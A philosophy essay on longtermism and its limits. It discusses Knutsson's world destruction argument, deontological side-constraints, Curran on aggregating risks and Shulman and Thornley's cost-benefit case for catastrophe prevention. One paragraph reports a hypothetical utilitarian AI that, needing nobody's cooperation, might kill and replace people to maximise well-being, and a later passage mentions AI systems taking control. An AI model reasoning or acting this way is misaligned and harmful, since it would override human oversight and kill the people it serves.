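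Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a case in which a utilitarian would have to approve of killing everyone. He wants to defend negative utilitarianism against R. N. Smart's objection about the ruler with a painless weapon by showing that ordinary utilitarianism faces an objection at least as bad. Dale Jamieson had described the basic problem in 1984, which is that a utilitarian apparently can't object to painlessly killing everybody and replacing them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived.

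In Knutsson's version, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified beings or conscious machines. The killing would be right because total future well-being would be slightly greater. With 10¹⁶ good lives at stake, an improvement of one part in a million is enough to justify it. This holds even if the victims live in a paradise without suffering.

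Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. A police officer who shoots an attacker, or a vet who puts down an injured animal, kills to stop something worse, and these are among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Making room for happier beings does not seem like a good enough reason. (He also believes that positive well-being does not exist, which most people will reject, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.)

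The appeal of replacing humanity with beings who live better lives does little to excuse killing people to bring that about. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and asks why we would not step down in favour of beings who could live far better lives. But Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind. People could die at the end of their normal lives and be succeeded by the robots, which would give the same F with no transition deaths.

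### Rights, and when they give way

Most people would say that the killer violates the victims' rights. Such rights limit how anyone may pursue good outcomes, and philosophers call these limits *side-constraints*. A side-constraint would forbid the ruler to shoot a million people even if that were the only way to stop a rival from shooting two million others, whereas a goal of minimising violations would favour the shooting. A side-constraint would also forbid starting a war to free humanity from a peaceful loss, even if the survivors would certainly recover.

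A difficulty with an absolute constraint is that it forbids killing one innocent person even to prevent the deaths of everyone else. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell notes, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, that *moderate deontologists* let even the most serious constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. Their view is sensible when a few thousand lives are at stake, but it gives people little protection from being killed when the stakes are astronomical.

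Suppose someone may kill one innocent person only if doing so saves at least a million lives. By the same ratio, killing a million people requires saving 10¹² lives. If F = 100 stands for 10¹⁶ lives, turning peaceful loss into the smooth transition adds 9 × 10¹⁵ lives, which is 9,000 times the requirement. If the rule counts expected lives saved, the ruler needs only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of success.

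A moderate deontologist can avoid this by restricting what counts towards the threshold. One option is to count only people who exist or will exist anyway, so that creating extra happy people never justifies killing anyone. Another is to require near certainty that the killing is necessary and will work. Both restrictions still allow killing one person to save a billion living people from certain death, and both need a justification besides the bad result they avoid. Person-affecting views can provide one for the first. The second fits the way courts and ordinary people treat claims of necessity, since they would not excuse a massacre because it had a one-in-9,000 chance of success.

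Greaves and MacAskill's answer about the guillotine also allows exceptions. If the prohibition on mass killing is only close to absolute, a large enough future could still override it. Their answer therefore depends mostly on their claim that a harmless alternative almost always exists. That claim is plausible for any decision a government or charity is likely to face, but it does not apply to Knutsson's case, where killing everyone is the best option by stipulation.

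### Would the promised future arrive?

Herzen and Berlin stressed that the sacrifice is certain but the reward is uncertain. Expected value calculations already account for that uncertainty. With 9 × 10¹⁵ lives to gain, the ruler's million killings have a positive expected value if their chance of working is greater than one in 9 billion. Ordinary modesty about forecasts would not bring the probability down that far.

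A stronger objection is that the killings might make the future worse. A ruler who can shoot a million people has probably also silenced anyone who might tell him he is wrong. If he makes a worthless permanent dictatorship one percentage point more likely, and the future would otherwise contain 10¹⁶ good lives, the expected loss is 10¹⁴ lives, or 100 million times the number he shot. The medieval enthusiasts whom Greaves and MacAskill imagine spreading Christianity by force would have been just as confident as he is. These risks give a total utilitarian an excellent reason not to trust such plans, but that reason would disappear if the facts about rulers and institutions were different.

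Knutsson accepts that utilitarians also have strong tactical reasons to compromise, because people who fear a group will not help it with its most important aims. He adds that, on some theories of rational choice, my decision is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide. If I kill people for the sake of my values, I should expect more of those agents to do the same for values I dislike. In a big enough universe, that could outweigh whatever I gained.

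A commenter on *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* calls this sort of killing monomaniacal and overconfident, and says that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to not doing it. Knutsson answers by imagining a totalitarian leader who can dominate everyone else on Earth and has the technology to kill and replace everybody, except perhaps a small group of close allies. Nobody would then be left to retaliate or withdraw their trust.

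Some utilitarians reply that good people should develop a firm disposition against killing rather than calculate in such cases, because people with that disposition generally do more good. Knutsson objects that the killing would still be right according to utilitarianism, even if a well-trained utilitarian couldn't bring herself to do it. The best disposition may also vary between people, and a president or dictator might do more good by being prepared to kill when enough is at stake.

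These replies are weaker for more powerful agents, which depend less on others and are harder to stop, and weakest for an agent that needs nobody's cooperation. Knutsson's examples include an AI system with utilitarian values, which might use people as raw material for beings that produce well-being more efficiently. He thinks a careful and peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best even for a utilitarian, because an attempt to replace everyone could fail and lose vast amounts of well-being. This argument would not deter a utilitarian who was confident enough that the attempt would succeed.

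### How much can high stakes require?

Greaves and MacAskill use the size of the stakes to argue for something much milder than killing. Their first premise is that when the stakes are high, people must choose a near-best option if doing so violates no serious constraint and requires no large sacrifice. They add that the most important decisions today, such as where to give money and which career to pursue, meet these conditions.

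It follows that one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If far-future effects matter as much as they think, this option will also be near-best for the far future. They support the first premise by pointing out how hard it is to accept Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. They also mention wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and run considerable risks.

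This argument is about failing to save people. Someone who follows it might let people die of malaria because her money could do more good elsewhere, but she does not cause their deaths. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure how much people must give up in total. They suggest that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, rich societies are far below it.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. She thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start, so people have some choice about whom they help and how. Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with a case where helping requires no sacrifice. A person is drowning, and your finger rests on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing the button and explain that you are committed to promoting music. If a second button supported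 the arts and only one button could work, some people might think you could choose the arts over saving one life, but surely not over stopping a genocide.

Chappell's case is convincing for rescues that require no sacrifice. It shows less about choosing between saving people who are dying now and slightly improving the odds for people far in the future, because both options help somebody and the dying can complain if you don't save them.

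Mogensen uses an example from Scanlon to press this kind of complaint. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, we must interrupt a World Cup match that will otherwise last another hour. Many people think we ought to free him however many viewers are enjoying the match. If they are right and enjoyment adds up across viewers, then with a big enough audience we ought to free him even though leaving him there would be better overall and the stakes are enormous.

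Mogensen argues against the broader principle that high stakes make constraints and prerogatives insignificant. But the example is also a problem for Greaves and MacAskill's narrower principle, because leaving Jones where he is would be failing to save him rather than attacking him, and freeing him would require no sacrifice from the rescuer.

Mogensen uses a series of cases to argue that the enjoyment of enough viewers can outweigh Jones's pain. Sparing a very large number of people pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than sparing Jones. Sparing an even larger number of people slightly milder pain is better again, and so on until we reach viewers annoyed by an interruption. If each outcome is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. He doesn't think the same reasoning works for what we ought to do, because even if we ought to choose each option over the one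 before, it need not follow that we ought to choose the last over the first.

He gives an example with a runaway train. You ought to divert it from five people towards one woman, killing her, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push a woman in front of the train, which would stop it but leave her with a life barely worth living. But if the woman you could push is the one who would be killed by diverting the train, it isn't true that you ought to divert it rather than push her, because pushing her would leave her better off and nobody worse off.

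### Ten patients or a hundred million people at risk

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) applies this way of thinking to spending on the future. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund research that would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe killing everyone in a country of 100 million people, from one in a million to one in two million. On average, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

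Curran asks what *claim* each person has on Arthur's help. The strength of a claim depends on how much his choice affects that person's well-being. Each patient has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, while each of the 100 million has a claim to be spared an extra risk of one in two million. If we compare claims one at a time and never add them up, Arthur should help the patients, because each of their claims is far stronger.

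Some theories allow people's claims to be added together in a limited way. Ten people facing quadriplegia may together have a stronger case than one person facing death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to be *relevant* when someone else's life is at stake. Curran tests for relevance by asking whether a person is permitted to refuse to save someone else from the larger burden if that means bearing the smaller one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road, and he ought to cross even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant next to almost certain death, and no number of such risks can outweigh the patients' claims.

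A natural objection is that a death matters just as much if we don't know in advance who will die. If each of the 100 million people faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and 50 with it. Arthur could then expect to prevent around 50 deaths, and Curran agrees that this could justify choosing the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, and there is a 99.99995% chance that the research makes no difference. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible complaints to one two-millionth of its strength, and concludes that Arthur must still choose the patients.

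Much then depends on how we group decisions. A foundation that funded two million unrelated projects like Arthur's would probably prevent at least one catastrophe and save 100 million people. It could offer the patients the kind of justification that Arthur cannot, even though each of its projects would look unjustified on its own.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that refusing to add up small benefits rules out too much. A single British soldier in the Second World War hardly changed anyone else's prospects by fighting, and one voter hardly changes them by voting, yet people are sometimes obliged to fight or vote. They concede that these examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identified people. Curran accepts that her own argument also seems to condemn much of what governments do about natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently protect someone like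 Jones and also allow us to attend to catastrophic risks. Heikkinen (2022) finds the same conflict and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these limits on adding up benefits than to accommodate them.

Curran sets aside whether people who might never exist have any claims. If they don't, the case for preventing extinction for their sake is weaker still. But her argument doesn't help to justify putting other people in danger. She discusses a flight path that creates a small risk of a crash on an island. If an islander's complaint about being killed counted at full strength, nobody could fly, so she discounts the complaint by the improbability of the death. A company that gave everyone on Earth a 10% chance of dying would face 8 billion complaints, each 200,000 times as strong as the complaint of any one of Arthur's 100 million, though people might also have claims to any benefits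 the gamble could bring them.

### What may a democratic government spend?

The dispute matters less if preventing catastrophes is worthwhile for people alive today. Singer favours ways of reducing extinction risk that also help present and near-future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate what such a policy would be worth to the United States if future generations didn't matter. The chapter is in the essay collection that Greaves and colleagues edited.

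They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mostly on Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

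Their proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They value the lives saved using the method American agencies apply to road safety. If people will pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the "value of a statistical life" is $7 million.

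| | Cautious assumptions | More realistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | About $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

On the cautious assumptions, the measures save about 181,500 American lives on average, and $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or anyone born later.

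The least certain number is the reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend by judgement rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, the programme's benefits would fall short of its cost if the reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points. The more realistic values for lives and discounting lower that limit to 0.025.

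The estimate of a 17% risk over a century also assumes that every existential catastrophe from AI would kill at least 5 billion people, although AI systems might take control without killing so many. If only half of these catastrophes were that deadly, the risk would fall to about 12%. However, spreading Ord's estimate evenly over ten decades will seem too optimistic to those who, like Christiano, expect most of the danger from AI in the next few years.

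This case for spending is also less vulnerable to Curran's objection than Arthur's research is. On the cautious assumptions, the spending lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade. It is far from obvious that Harry would have to accept a risk that large to save a stranger, so claims of this strength may well be relevant and add up.

Shulman and Thornley contrast their proposal with a *strong longtermist policy*, which treats the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. A government that followed this policy might pay researchers large salaries to abandon even slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for this, and its caution about new technology could deny people cures. Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that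 a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They also see clear moral objections to imposing it, and say that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

They believe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, because the best measures pass its test and each further measure adds less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of escape would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection had already halved the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

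The two policies would still have different priorities. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance of one that becomes an existential catastrophe. A government that counts lives in the near term will therefore put more effort into preventing nuclear war than one that considers only F.

Refuges designed to help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild would save few people now alive but could matter greatly to the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, they argue, but should commit to not pushing governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens accept. Otherwise people may reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power, and refuse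 to work with them on measures that benefit everyone.

This compromise limits what a government can take from its own voters but gives much less protection to people who have no vote. A majority might accept a policy that made its own country safer by killing a million people abroad, and a cost-benefit analysis that counted only American lives would leave out those deaths. The constraint against killing is therefore still needed to protect people who have no vote.
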